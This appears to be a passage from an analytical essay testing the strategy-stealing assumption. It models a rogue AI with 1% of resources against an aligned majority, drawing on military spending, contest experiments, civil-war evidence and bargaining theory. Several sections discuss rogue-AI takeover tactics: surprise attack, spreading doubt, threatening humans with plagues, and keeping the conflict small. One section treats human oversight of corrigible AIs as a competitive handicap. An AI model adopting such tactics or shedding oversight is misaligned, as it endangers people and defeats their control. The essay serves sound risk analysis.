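If subsistence would cost more than GDP, the surplus counts as zero. The three researchers mainly use a subsistence cost of $3 per person per day, or $1,095 a year. One version of the data, *cow_sdp_gdp*, measures GDP in 2011 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

Suppose the majority commits its whole surplus and a rogue with 1% of all resources commits everything it has. At m = 1, the rogue's chance of winning depends on how rich the majority is.

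| Majority's output per person | Share needed for subsistence | Rogue's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| $55,000 (roughly the United States) | 2% | 1.0% |
| $14,000 | 8% | 1.1% |
| $2,000 (a very poor country) | 55% | 2.2% |
| $1,217 | 90% | 9.2% |

The $14,000 row is close to the world average. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) estimates that world military spending in 2025 was $352 per person, or 2.5% of GDP, which implies output of about $14,000 per person. The 8% is approximate, because converting the subsistence cost to 2025 prices would raise it and allowing for lower prices in poor countries would reduce it.

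So survival alone requires far less than nine tenths of the majority's resources. It would require that much only in a world with an output of about $1,200 per person, barely above subsistence.

The surplus overstates what a country could put into a war. People who build weapons need roads, tools and training as well as food, and machines wear out. Giving everyone exactly $3 a day would also take extremely strict rationing. But these problems would have to use up most of the surplus before the cost of subsistence gave the rogue anything like a 9% chance.

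By this measure, spending the same share of GDP on the military is a heavier burden for a poor country than for a rich one. A country that spends 5% of its GDP on arms uses about 5% of its surplus if its output is $55,000 per person, and 11% if its output is $2,000.

### Peacetime habits and wartime sacrifice

In peacetime, the majority commits far less than its surplus. World military spending is 2.5% of GDP, and the other 97.5% goes to consumption, investment and civilian government. If the majority committed only that 2.5%, a rogue with 1% of all resources would have a 29% chance of winning at m = 1.

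Countries at war spend a much larger share of their income on their militaries than countries at peace. In 2025, according to SIPRI, Israel spent 7.8% of its GDP on its military, Russia 7.5% and Ukraine 40%. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States spent roughly two fifths of its national income on the military, and Britain and the Soviet Union more than half. Estimates for older wars are less certain. ICPSR's *New tool enables more robust research on world military spending* (2026) describes a dataset whose makers merged 76 measures of military spending because the existing series had gaps and used different currencies and methods.

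Here are the rogue's chances if the aligned majority committed the same share of its resources as each of these countries:

| Majority's commitment | Rogue's chance at m = 1 | Rogue's chance at m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (world, 2025) | 29% | 14% |
| 7.5% (Russia, 2025) | 12% | 1.8% |
| 7.8% (Israel, 2025) | 11% | 1.6% |
| 40% (Ukraine, 2025) | 2.5% | 0.06% |
| 50% (less than Britain at its wartime peak) | 2.0% | 0.04% |

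Christiano's assumption that humans spend a tenth of their resources on the contest fits a country in a serious war that doesn't threaten its existence, but it is too low for a country fighting to survive. In the guns-versus-butter model, a majority facing a rogue with 1% of resources would commit 40% of its resources if it valued survival at about 15 times all current resources.

Ukraine also shows how much customary consumption a country can give up in a war. Its military spending was 3.7% of GDP in 2016, and by 2025 it took up 63% of the government's budget. Russia has moved in the same direction, though less far. SIPRI reports that Russia's civilian "social policy" budget has shrunk steadily since 2022, while the military part of social policy has grown every year.

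But Ukraine didn't pay for all of this itself. Its partners gave or lent its government $52.2 billion in 2025, about a quarter of its GDP. If Ukraine would have had to cut its military budget by that amount without this money, it committed only 15% of its own output, and the rogue's chance at that level is 6.3%. The aligned majority would have no outside partners to cover its civilian budget, since it includes everyone who might help.

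These percentages have other limitations. They compare one year's spending with one year's output, but an army also uses weapons bought in earlier years. SIPRI's figures leave out civil defence, which might matter a great deal against an AI. They also include aircraft carriers and much else that might be of little use against a rogue AI hiding in data centres.

Timing may matter more than any of this. The United States took several years to go from a small peacetime military to its wartime peak. A rogue AI that wins quickly faces only what the majority has committed in peacetime, but a war lasting years gives the majority time to mobilise its economy. The rogue AI's chance of winning falls from 29% to about 2% if the majority mobilises, which gives it a strong reason to attack by surprise.

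Mobilising might also take less from civilians than the models suggest, because the models hold total resources fixed. *Guns and Growth* (Ilzetzki, 2025) surveys research on military build-ups and reports a broad consensus that economies expand at least somewhat to accommodate them. Suppose each unit of guns takes only half a unit of butter from the majority, because previously unemployed people make the rest. If the majority's survival is not at stake, its best reply to a rogue with 1% of resources then rises from putting 9% of all resources into guns to putting in 13%, and the rogue's chance of winning falls from 10% to 7.1%.

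A long mobilisation is harder to sustain. *The Economics of War* (2026) simulates how growth depends on military spending in the United States and Iran. By its equation, the American economy grows by 2.7% a year with no military spending, by 3.6% when military spending is just under 5% of GDP, and not at all at about 15%. The paper concludes that a rich economy can sustain military spending that would ruin a weaker one. Its exact thresholds deserve little weight, because the simulation is theoretical and its results for Iran are inconsistent. The printed equation has Iran's economy shrinking at every level of military spending, even zero, while the text describes a narrow range without decline. Still, a majority that stops growing to fight a rogue AI becomes weaker relative to any other rogue AI that is still investing.

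### People as a weak point

The majority also has to keep people alive, which money for food and housing doesn't guarantee. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano points out that an AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release a plague or destroy the ecosystems that people depend on. The majority can't make the same threat, because the AI doesn't need to breathe or eat. The threat might win concessions even if the AI never carried it out.

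Protecting people takes resources that the majority could otherwise use against the rogue. If the majority commits 40% of its resources but needs half of that to protect its population, the rogue's chance of winning at m = 1 rises from 2.5% to 4.8%. The majority also has to protect people wherever they live, while the rogue can choose where to strike.

Christiano thinks the underlying problem is that humans are the source of the majority's values as well as something it values. An AI that aims to do what a certain person wants needs that person alive to find out what they want, whereas a paperclip maximiser can store its goal in a file and copy it. Christiano considers the extreme remedy of putting people into some form of storage and reviving them after the danger has passed. He thinks this would work and almost certainly won't be necessary, but that most people would be very unhappy with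 a world where it was.

Machines also have weak points, such as power stations, chip factories and cooling. If the rogue in the example above also has to spend half of its effort protecting itself, its chance falls back to 2.5%. Human fragility helps the rogue only if protecting people takes a larger share of the majority's effort than protecting machines takes of the rogue's. That is likely if the rogue can survive as a few hidden copies, and less likely if it needs large data centres to fight. The majority's AIs run on the same kinds of machines, so the majority is vulnerable to attacks on machines as well as on people.

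If an aligned AI serves a particular person's wishes, a rogue AI could also redirect it by changing that person's mind. *The strategy-stealing assumption* suggests defending against this by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions. Christiano expects this to be harder on people than physical protection, because they may be fairly happy to keep away from physical dangers but would give up much more by cutting themselves off from one another.

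Christiano also imagines that it might be easier to win people over to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to a subtle set of values. Anyone with the simple ideology could then gain influence by persuasion in a way that others couldn't copy. He thinks this problem matters more than the danger of someone manipulating an AI's owner, because it arises even before powerful AI exists.

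The odds formula shows roughly how much a rogue AI could gain from persuasion. Suppose the majority commits a tenth of its resources, so a rogue with 1% of the total has a 9.2% chance of winning at m = 1. If the rogue persuades the holders of another 1% to hand over all of it, its chance rises to about 17%. It gains just as much by convincing the majority that the danger is exaggerated, so that they commit a twentieth instead of a tenth. Spreading doubt is probably easier than winning people's loyalty, because people who don't want to give up resources for a war already have a motive to believe they don't need to.

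### Restraint and oversight

People and the AIs that serve them may refuse to use cruel or reckless methods even when these would help them win. Carlsmith treats this as a kind of alignment tax, a disadvantage that comes from having an AI pursue good ends. Researchers usually use the term for the extra difficulty of building an AI that does what people want. Carlsmith also applies it to disadvantages that come from the content of the AI's values, such as deontological constraints, which forbid certain acts whatever their benefits. Better engineering can remove the difficulty of building the AI, but an AI that perfectly follows a rule against killing bystanders is still at a disadvantage against one that has no such rule.

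Christiano is less worried about recklessness. A rogue that doesn't care whether the world survives can use risky technologies that a careful majority would avoid, but he thinks it is much easier to destroy the world on purpose than by accident. Few people are trying to destroy it, but he thinks there are enough of them that accidents are not the bigger danger. He says this depends on the technology of the day and that he could easily be wrong.

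He takes scruples about how to acquire resources more seriously. He writes that strong scruples probably break the strategy-stealing assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone who lacks them. But he expects, though not confidently, that most short-term preferences are compatible with defence and acquiring resources.

Restraint would have to put the majority at a large disadvantage to matter as much as mobilisation. Suppose the majority commits 40% of its resources, like Ukraine, but the rogue's ruthless methods make each unit of its effort five times as effective. The rogue's chance at m = 1 is then 11%, about the same as if it had no such advantage and the majority committed only about a fifth as much (7.8%, like Israel).

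People relax their scruples under threat. Britain and the United States both condemned the bombing of civilians in 1939 and were bombing whole cities a few years later. An aligned AI might be less flexible if its developers had made its rules permanent. The majority could lose some battles as a result, but the rules would also protect people from a majority that had stopped caring how it won.

Oversight also puts the majority at a disadvantage. Christiano's aligned AIs are corrigible, meaning they let their users correct them and stay in control. Wei Dai's doubt about copying subtle strategies applies especially to these AIs, because they would have to respect their users' mistakes. Christiano replied that if a user expects the resources others are gathering to be more useful, the user's AI should gather the same kind. Dai answered that a person playing chess against a superhuman program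 may know that it is building a better position but have no idea how to do the same, and that the only remedy is to let another program choose all the moves.

Dai's example is persuasive where the decisions are as hard for humans to judge as those of a chess program. A government can understand that it needs more power stations without understanding every step of an AI's plan to build them. It would find it harder to oversee a fast conflict between AIs, where waiting for human approval could mean losing. In the formula, slow or poor decisions reduce what each unit of the majority's effort achieves, just as scruples do. If people gave up oversight to avoid this loss of effectiveness, they would need to be very sure that their AIs were aligned.

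### Stopping the rogue outright

Christiano noted that the majority can also stop the rogue instead of competing with it. Governments can freeze bank accounts, restrict the sale of chips and order a company to switch off its machines, while a rogue AI can do none of this to the majority.

These measures could require very little compared with fighting. If they made each unit of the majority's effort ten times as effective, then at m = 1 a majority that committed a tenth of its resources would do as well as one that committed everything without them. A rogue with 1% of resources would then have a 1% chance of winning.

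To stop a rogue AI, the majority has to find it, agree to act and remain a majority. Rohin Shah, commenting on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, thought humans would probably keep 99% of all resources if they started with that much, had solved alignment and weren't fighting one another. He found it less clear how they would get into that position. He usually worried about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment but deploy the AIs anyway, in which case he would expect unaligned AIs to end up with most of the resources.

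Christiano concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption isn't really true, but is close enough to the truth that people can basically act as if it were. Most readers who answered a poll on the essay's page were sceptical. The 23 who estimated the probability that he was right gave a median of 28%. Steven Byrnes, who has written about what it would take to defend the world against out-of-control AI, put it at 20%. The respondents were self-selected, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that people who know the argument well don't think size alone makes the majority safe.

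### Whether growth makes people cheaper

If AI makes the economy much larger, supporting people should take a smaller share of it, because a person needs about the same amount of food however productive the economy is. If world output per person rose tenfold, subsistence would take less than 1% of it instead of 8%.

Keeping everyone at today's standard of living would also take a smaller share of output as the economy grew. Suppose people now insist on consuming 90% of output, leaving 10% for the conflict. If output rises tenfold and they want no more than before, their consumption takes only 9%. Carl Shulman made a related argument about the far future in a 2012 blog post, "Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading". He argued that a civilisation that wants happy lives has to give up only a small part of its resources to have them.

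So far, though, people have wanted more as they have become richer. The table shows what happens after output rises tenfold, depending on how much people's wants grow each time output doubles. The rogue has 1% of resources throughout, m is 1, and the majority commits everything that people don't insist on consuming.

| Growth in wants each time output doubles | Share of output people insist on consuming | Rogue's chance of winning |
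|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 1.1% |
| 41% | 28% | 1.4% |
| 87% | 71% | 3.4% |
| 100% | 90% | 9.2% |

Growth helps the majority a great deal unless wants keep up with output almost exactly. In the third row, people consume more than seven times as much as before, and the rogue's chance still falls by almost two thirds.

The majority may not commit more just because it can. In 2025, SIPRI found that average military spending was 1.2% of GDP in the Americas, 1.8% in Africa and 3.8% in the Middle East. This suggests that countries respond to danger more than to wealth. A majority with no survival stake would still commit only about 9% of its resources against a rogue with 1%, so growth makes the majority safer only if people understand what they could lose.

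AI would also change what feeding people contributes to a war. In the Second World War, the people who ate the food also built the tanks, so part of civilian consumption was a cost of producing weapons. Carlsmith expects human labour to become wildly uncompetitive once AI is advanced enough. He distinguishes labour from the values that direct it and the things those values protect. When parents hire a security guard for their children, the parents supply the values, the guard supplies the labour, and the children are what the parents value. Similarly, AIs could work and fight on people's behalf while people lived apart from the competition. Human consumption would then contribute nothing to the war effort, but it could also be a very small part of a very large economy.

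This separation is harder if people also care about the workers. Carlsmith worries that intense competition would strip away consciousness and leisure because they are inefficient. If the majority's AIs could suffer, treating them decently would take more resources as the majority put more of them to work, so growth wouldn't reduce the share of resources it takes. The effect might still be small. If a majority that committed 40% of its resources to the fight let its AI workers rest a tenth of the time, a rogue with 1% of resources would have a 2.7% chance of winning instead of 2.5%.

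## What experiments and wars show

The calculations so far assume that both sides know what they stand to gain and choose their best reply to each other, but people often do neither. Laboratory contests show how far people depart from the predictions, and wars show whether the same motives matter when the stakes are much larger than the small sums used in experiments.

### Rich and poor players

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the paradox of power in 24 experiments with 279 people. Players could earn money by producing or by fighting over what had been produced, as in the guns-versus-butter model. In equilibrium, poorer players put a larger fraction of their resources into fighting than richer players do. If players cooperated, they would fight less and earn more in total than in equilibrium.

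The results were much closer to equilibrium than to cooperation, and they supported the paradox of power. Players did move somewhat towards cooperation, more so by the sixteenth round and when they kept the same partner throughout. Durham and colleagues suggest that the players were learning to cooperate. A rogue AI and the aligned majority would also face the same opponent throughout, but they couldn't learn this way if the first decisive victory ended the conflict.

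The guns-versus-butter model shows roughly how decisive conflict must be for the richer side to gain on the poorer one, the reversal Hirshleifer described. Suppose both sides are equally productive and the majority has no survival stake. A side with a fifth of all resources can then expect more than a fifth of the output as long as m, the decisiveness parameter, is below about 3.2. For a rogue with 1% of resources, the limit is about 3.7. At m = 4, that rogue would win 0.9% of the time, slightly less than its resource share.

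People in contest experiments also tend to spend too much. Roman Sheremeta reviewed 30 such experiments in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (2013) and found that median spending was 72% above equilibrium. In one of his own experiments, about two fifths of the subjects paid for a chance to win a prize worth nothing, so some people seem to value winning for its own sake. Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta report in a 2015 survey that unequal abilities or prize values usually discourage effort, as theory predicts.

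If both sides overspend by the same proportion, the odds don't change. But a small rogue that has already committed everything can't overspend, so human enthusiasm for winning would help only the majority. A majority with a stake of 100 units should spend 9 units against a rogue that has 1. If it spent 72% more, the rogue's chance of winning at m = 1 would fall from 10% to 6.1%. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether governments overspend as experimental subjects do.

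### Attackers and defenders

In most contest experiments both players want the same prize, but a rogue AI would try to take what the majority already has. *Costly Peace and Wasteful Conflict* (Reddmann, Pliskin and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of conflict with 121 pairs of participants at Leiden University. One member of each pair was the attacker and the other the defender, and they played 60 rounds. In every round, each player received 20 units and decided how much to spend on the conflict. If the attacker spent more than the defender, the attacker took everything the defender had left. Otherwise both kept what they hadn't spent. If the attacker spent 8 and the defender 5, for example, the attacker finished with 27 units and the defender with nothing.

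In 59 of the pairs, both players could also invest in production. A successful investment returned 30 units but required either 9 or 17, with equal probability, and players didn't know which when they invested. To be certain of success, a player had to invest 17 of their 20 units, leaving 3 for attack or defence. The other 62 pairs could only fight or keep their units. The actual averages below follow from the published regression estimates.

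| | Attackers: predicted | Attackers: actual | Defenders: predicted | Defenders: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict spending, no production | 5.0 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Conflict spending, with production | 4.9 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Earnings, no production | 20.0 | 15.8 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Earnings, with production | 33.5 | 29.9 | 11.0 | 14.5 |

Defenders spent more than attackers in both versions. They had more to lose, since a successful attack took everything they had left, while if the attack failed, the attacker lost only what it had spent. So attacking doesn't in itself lead a side to commit more. This experiment can't test whether having fewer resources leads a side to commit more, because both players started with 20 units.

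Attackers also earned less on average than they could have by never attacking. In the version without production, they would have kept all 20 units, but they finished with an average of 15.8. With production, an attacker who invested 17 units every round and never attacked would have earned 33, about 3 more than the average. Reddmann and colleagues note that others have attributed such behaviour to overconfidence, competitive arousal and wrong beliefs about the opponent. They cite several experiments in which spending departed from equilibrium, including one by Chowdhury and others from 2018. A rogue AI might not share these weaknesses, and would then attack less often than the students did and time its attacks better.

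The production option reduced attackers' spending on conflict by 44% and defenders' by 40%. The equilibrium predicted a fall of only about 1% for attackers, and nearly all of the actual fall came from the disappearance of overspending. The result is therefore weaker evidence that opportunity cost restrains attackers than it first appears. Perhaps people are less inclined to fight for the sake of it when they have something useful to do. If so, the result would be little evidence of how an AI that doesn't overspend would behave.

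Reddmann and colleagues conclude that production increased inequality. It roughly doubled both sides' earnings, which widened the gap between them from 8.3 units to 15.4 but left attackers earning about 2.1 times as much as defenders. The equilibrium prediction was worse for defenders, with attackers earning 2.5 times as much without production and 3 times as much with it.

Defenders also reacted to attacks more than attackers reacted to defences. For each extra unit that an attacker spent in one round, the defender spent about a third of a unit more in the next. When production was possible, the defender also cut its investment by about a quarter of a unit. This reaction comes too late against an opponent that needs to win only once. A rogue AI might therefore plan a single large attack, because a series of small ones would lead the majority to strengthen its defences.

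In seven of the 121 pairs, neither player spent anything on conflict in any of the 60 rounds. The low stakes may have made this easier. Each unit was worth €0.20, so an endowment was worth €4, and players were paid for only four rounds.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to show that poverty makes people fight, because fighting also makes people poor. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, avoided this problem by using world prices, which violence in a single Colombian town barely affects. They followed more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005, during a civil war between left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government. When the world price of a commodity changed, they compared the change in violence in places that produced a lot of it with the change elsewhere.

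Between 1997 and 2003, the price of coffee fell by 68%. This led to 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks, 22% more clashes and 14% more deaths in the average coffee-growing municipality, compared with places that grew none. Wages and working hours also fell most where farmers grew the most coffee, so people there gave up less by joining an armed group. The price of oil had the opposite effect, and its 137% rise between 1998 and 2005 led to 14% more paramilitary attacks in oil-producing municipalities. Local governments there collected more revenue, and armed groups kidnapped more politicians and other leaders.

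Dube and Vargas found the same contrast for six other exports. Higher prices for sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco reduced violence, while higher prices for coal and gold increased it. They also used satellite data to check whether coffee farmers had switched to coca, which might have brought drug violence, and found no sign that they had.

The sizes of these effects are less certain than their directions. An earlier draft of *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2008) estimated that the fall in coffee prices increased the four kinds of violence by only 4% to 8%.

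The draft sets out a model that explains why coffee and oil differ. Workers can take an ordinary job at a wage w or join an armed group that steals part of everyone's income. If F of the L workers become fighters, they steal a fraction S of all income. Capital K earns a return r. Workers keep joining until a fighter's share of the loot equals the wage that an ordinary worker has left after the theft:

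(S/F) × [rK + w(L − F)] = (1 − S) × w

Dividing both sides by w gives

(S/F) × [(r/w)K + L − F] = 1 − S

In this model, prices affect fighting only through r/w, the return to capital relative to wages, much as stakes and costs affect the fixed-prize contest only through V/c. Growing coffee takes a lot of labour, so a higher coffee price raises wages relative to the return on capital and draws people away from fighting. Producing oil takes much more capital than labour, so a higher oil price raises the value of the loot relative to wages.

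Evidence from other countries is mostly similar. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2021), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, combined results from 46 natural experiments. Price changes had no effect on conflict on average, but the effect differed by commodity. Higher prices for labour-intensive farm products reduced conflict, while higher prices for oil and for minerals that are easy to dig up and steal increased it.

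Data from 118 countries between 1957 and 2007 imply that a typical rise in farm prices (one standard deviation) makes civil war about 30% less likely to break out in a given year, according to Ciccone (2025), *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*. The one study in that meta-analysis that looked for such an effect found little evidence of one. Ciccone traces this to the study's price index, which gave each crop a weight that changed with a country's exports. The index could therefore change because a country exported less of a crop, perhaps owing to unrest, even when world prices stayed the same. Ciccone's estimate uses fixed weights instead. Prices of oil and minerals mostly had no significant effect in the same analysis, so the evidence that a richer prize starts civil wars is weaker.

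These studies show that opportunity cost affects how much people fight, but not who wins. They also concern people who can choose between farming and joining an armed group. The closest equivalent for a rogue AI would be the people it might hire. In Colombia, the paramilitaries paid more than the minimum wage, and even guerrillas who received no regular salary got food and clothing. If AI lowered wages, a rogue AI with money could recruit people for less.

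An economy run by AI would resemble the oil industry more than coffee farming, since most of its wealth would be in data centres and power stations that need few workers. In the Colombian model, growth in such an economy raises the value of what can be seized relative to wages, and so increases conflict. But a rogue AI would use chips in place of workers. If chips earn more, the rogue has more to gain by seizing other chips, but it also gives up more income by using its own to fight. The Colombian evidence doesn't show which of these opposing effects would be larger.

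### Small wars that strong states lost

In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), Andrew Mack argued that great powers sometimes lose to much weaker opponents because an imbalance of power creates an imbalance of interests. The weaker side can't invade the stronger one, so the stronger side isn't fighting for its survival. It fights a limited war, and as its losses grow, its citizens and politicians begin to ask whether the war is worth it. The weaker side is fighting for its independence or its existence, which makes almost any sacrifice seem justified. It can win by holding out until the stronger side gives up, even if it never defeats the stronger army.

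Vietnam was Mack's main example. At its peak in 1968, the war cost the United States a little over 2% of its GDP. If an aligned majority committed the same share of its resources, a rogue that held 1% of all resources and committed all of them would have about a 30% chance of winning at m = 1.

American strategy in Vietnam relied on killing enemy soldiers until North Vietnam and its allies in the South could bear no more. To measure how much they were prepared to lose, John Mueller's *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam* (1980) compared battle deaths as a share of prewar population across international and colonial wars since 1816. Even after a large adjustment for exaggerated body counts, the communist side had accepted losses at about twice Japan's rate in the Second World War. Very few countries had ever suffered as much and kept fighting. The United States lost about 58,000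 people, or 0.03% of its population.

The Soviet Union and China supplied North Vietnam with weapons, so its sacrifices don't show that commitment alone won the war. Japan lost the Second World War despite also accepting enormous losses.

Ivan Arreguín-Toft offered a rival explanation in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001). He counted wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side was at least ten times as powerful as the other, measuring power as population multiplied by the size of the armed forces. The weaker side won about 29% of these wars, and its share rose from about 12% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 55% after 1950. Arreguín-Toft argued that Mack's theory can't explain this rise, because the weaker side's interest in survival was just as strong in 1820. He also pointed out that strong states often treat distant wars as vital, as American leaders did in Vietnam when they feared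 that other countries would fall to communism one after another.

He argues that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. A side can fight directly, by attacking the enemy's armed forces or defending against them, or indirectly, by guerrilla warfare or attacks on civilians. When both sides used the same approach, the stronger one won 76% of the time. When they used opposite approaches, the weaker one won 63% of the time. In the odds formula at m = 1, raising the weaker side's chance of winning from 24% to 63% would take a little over five times as much effort from that side.

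This matters for the strategy-stealing assumption because most of the strong states that lost could have used their opponents' approach but didn't, at least not in time. An aligned majority might make the same mistake against a rogue AI that avoids direct confrontation. But the figures may exaggerate the effect of strategy, since weak groups often choose guerrilla warfare where mountains, jungles or local sympathy already give them a good chance of winning.

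How decisive a conflict with a rogue AI would be can't be determined from these wars. Suppose the stronger side had exactly ten times the resources in every war. With equal commitment and m = 1, the weaker side would win 9% of the time. It actually won 29%, which could mean either that m was 1 and it committed about four times as large a fraction of its resources as the stronger side, or that commitments were equal and m was about 0.4. Equal commitment can't explain the results after 1950 at any value of m, because the formula then gives the weaker side at most an even chance. The weaker side must have committed more, fought more effectively, or had an easier aim.

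Sung-Ha Hwang's *Technology of Military Conflict, Military Spending, and War* (2012) estimates a contest success function from battles in seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War. But a battle differs from a war, because a side can lose most of its battles and still outlast its opponent.

Starting in the 1960s, Colombia's two main guerrilla groups fought the government for decades. They never came close to taking over the country, but the government didn't defeat them either. In 1996 they had a combined income of $800 million, according to an estimate cited in the 2008 draft by Dube and Vargas. This was a little under 1% of Colombia's GDP, which makes the groups about as small relative to the Colombian economy as Christiano's rogue is relative to the world.

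### Applying the small-war argument to AI

The Vietnam War does not show that a rogue AI would beat a richer but less committed majority, because the majority's position would differ from that of the United States. The survival of the United States was not in question, it could bring its army home, and North Vietnam had no way of conquering it afterwards. If a rogue AI wanted everything, the majority would have nowhere to withdraw to.

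Mack's own theory therefore predicts a different result when the majority is fighting for its survival, because it then has the same reason to accept heavy losses as North Vietnam did, and far more resources. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 is a better comparison. Japanese leaders hoped that Americans would tire of a distant war and negotiate. But the attack persuaded Americans that the war was worth almost any effort, and Japan couldn't match the resources they put into it.

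The small-war argument fits one type of rogue well, an AI whose only aim is to be left alone on a few machines. Such an AI could win by making its removal require more effort or loss than the majority would accept, and the majority could let it win without serious harm. The argument fails as soon as the AI's aims grow and the majority notices.

The majority might not notice how much is at stake. In 1532, the Inca ruler Atahualpa came to meet Francisco Pizarro and fewer than 200 Spaniards at Cajamarca. He had an army of tens of thousands nearby, but he apparently didn't think such a small group was dangerous, and most of the men he brought with him carried no proper weapons. The Spaniards captured him that day. His capture shows that a much larger side can suffer a disastrous defeat while it still thinks little is at stake. It doesn't show how much commitment can achieve, because steel, horses,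 an Inca civil war and a smallpox epidemic also helped the Spaniards.

North Vietnam's willingness to suffer might also have no equivalent in an AI. A rogue that can restore its copies from a backup may not care when one is destroyed. Such a rogue would have no breaking point in Mueller's sense, and the majority would have to measure its progress by the chips, money and power it had taken from the rogue.

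A rogue AI that understood Mack's argument would try to keep the conflict looking like a small war. Suppose it has 1 unit of resources, the majority has 99, and they dispute a single unit that each values at 1. At m = 1, the prize is small enough for the rogue to match the majority's effort. Each side spends a quarter of a unit, and the rogue gains a quarter of a unit on average from each dispute. In an open conflict over all 100 units, it would win only a tenth of the time. The majority is mistaken to value the disputed unit at only 1, because losing it also makes the rogue stronger in every later dispute. A majority that looked ahead would fight much harder for the first unit.

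## Settling instead of fighting

A rogue AI and the aligned majority might settle instead of fighting. Fighting destroys output that either of them could use, so there is usually a way to divide the output that leaves both better off than a war over all of it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two people bargaining over $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the full $100. War is then worth $30 to each on average, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon asks why anyone fights when such splits exist.

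### The least each side will accept

Garfinkel and Skaperdas apply this reasoning to guns and butter. Each side will accept a settlement only if it gets at least what it expects to get by fighting. Suppose a rogue with 1% of all resources has a 10% chance of winning, as it does at m = 1 when it spends everything, and a fight would destroy 30% of output. By fighting, the rogue expects to get 10% of the remaining 70%, or 7% of output, and the majority expects to get 90% of that 70%, or 63%. A settlement saves the other 30%, so both sides gain from any division that gives the rogue between 7% and 37% of output.

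If the majority could make a single final offer, it would offer barely more than 7%. If the two sides instead shared the gain from avoiding war equally, the rogue would get

φp + (1 − φ)/2

where p is its chance of winning and φ is the fraction of output that survives a fight. Here that is 22%, more than twice its chance of winning. The second term doesn't depend on p, so even a rogue that was certain to lose would get 15%. That is believable only if removing such a weak rogue would really destroy 30% of output. If the majority could simply switch it off, φ would be close to 1 and the rogue would get little more than its chance of winning.

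Both sides still arm, because their arms determine the terms of the settlement. If two equal sides expect to share the gain equally, each puts 41% of its resources into guns at m = 1, compared with 50% if they expect to fight. By the same calculation, a rogue with 1% of resources still spends everything on guns, and the majority spends 8.1% of all resources on guns instead of 9%.

### When a fight costs the majority more

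A war could hurt people more than machines, and the table shows how this changes the bargain. The last column assumes the two sides share the gain equally.

| What a fight would do | Rogue's chance of winning | Least the rogue accepts | Least the majority accepts | Rogue's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy 30% of output, whoever wins | 10% | 7% | 63% | 22% |
| Destroy 50% if the majority wins, 30% if the rogue wins | 10% | 7% | 45% | 31% |
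| Destroy 50% if the majority wins, 10% if the rogue wins | 10% | 9% | 45% | 32% |
| Destroy 30%, and defeat would also cost the majority ten times all resources | 3% | 2% | 23% | 40% |

In the second row, the majority would concede up to 55% of output instead of 37%, even though the rogue is no more likely to win. Reducing the rogue's losses from fighting, as in the third row, has a much smaller effect, because a side that will probably lose expects little from fighting anyway.

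The last row shows a majority with a survival stake of 10, which has armed heavily and reduced the rogue's chance of winning to 3%. After arming, it has output worth about 67% of all resources. It would expect to keep 45% of all resources by fighting, but a 3% risk of losing ten times all resources is as bad as a certain loss of 30%. Fighting is therefore worth only 15% of all resources to the majority, or 23% of output. Fear of defeat makes the majority harder to beat, because it arms more heavily, but also makes it easier to intimidate. If it could trust the rogue to let people live, it would concede up to 77% of output to avoid a fight it would almost certainly win.

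Stakes also affect which settlements each side would accept, because Fearon measures the costs of war relative to what each side could gain. Suppose a fight would cost each side 5 units. That is 5% of a stake of 100 units and 25% of a stake of 20. A rogue with a stake of 100 and a 10% chance of winning would accept anything above 5% of the prize. A majority with the same stake would concede up to 15%, but one with a stake of 20 would concede up to 35%.

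### What keeps an AI at the table

Aydin Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* uses bargaining theory to examine whether people would stay at least as well off as they were before AI. If humans and the AI fail to agree on how to divide the resources, humans lose a fraction δ of what they had before AI, and the AI loses a fraction γ of what it could produce with all the resources and human help. Without human help, the AI could produce only a fraction θ of that amount.

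An AI that cares nothing for people can get θ − γ by refusing a deal, so the most it will leave them is

1 − θ + γ

Here 1 − θ is the value of human help to the AI, and γ is the damage humans can do to it. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands. People then need a tenth of all resources to live as well as before, by Mohseni's formula. If the AI could produce 90% of its full output by itself and would lose 5% in a conflict, it would leave them up to 15%, more than the tenth they need. If it no longer needed people at all, it would leave them at most 5%.

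The AI's loss, γ, is also likely to shrink as its productive capacity grows. If humans can destroy 5 units of output, an AI that could produce 100 units loses 5%, but one that could produce 1,000 loses only 0.5%. Raising the human cost of conflict, δ, never increases the share that humans get. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, people get only what they would have if talks failed, or what it takes to keep them working, whichever is more. Both sides may accept such a deal peacefully even if it leaves people worse off than they were before AI.

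Mohseni assumes that more capable AIs will depend less on people and be harder to hurt. The conclusion also fits a dominant AI better than a rogue with 1% of all resources. The majority has a great deal of leverage while the rogue is small, because it could destroy everything the rogue owns.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more optimistic. In this model, a superintelligent AI wants to make paperclips and puts no value on human welfare. It needs zinc that humans own, which it can buy or steal. If it steals, humans can do nothing, or they can take the zinc back and punish the AI at some loss to themselves. The AI likes unpunished theft best, then trade, then punished theft. It therefore trades if humans would lose less by punishing it than by accepting the theft, and steals otherwise.

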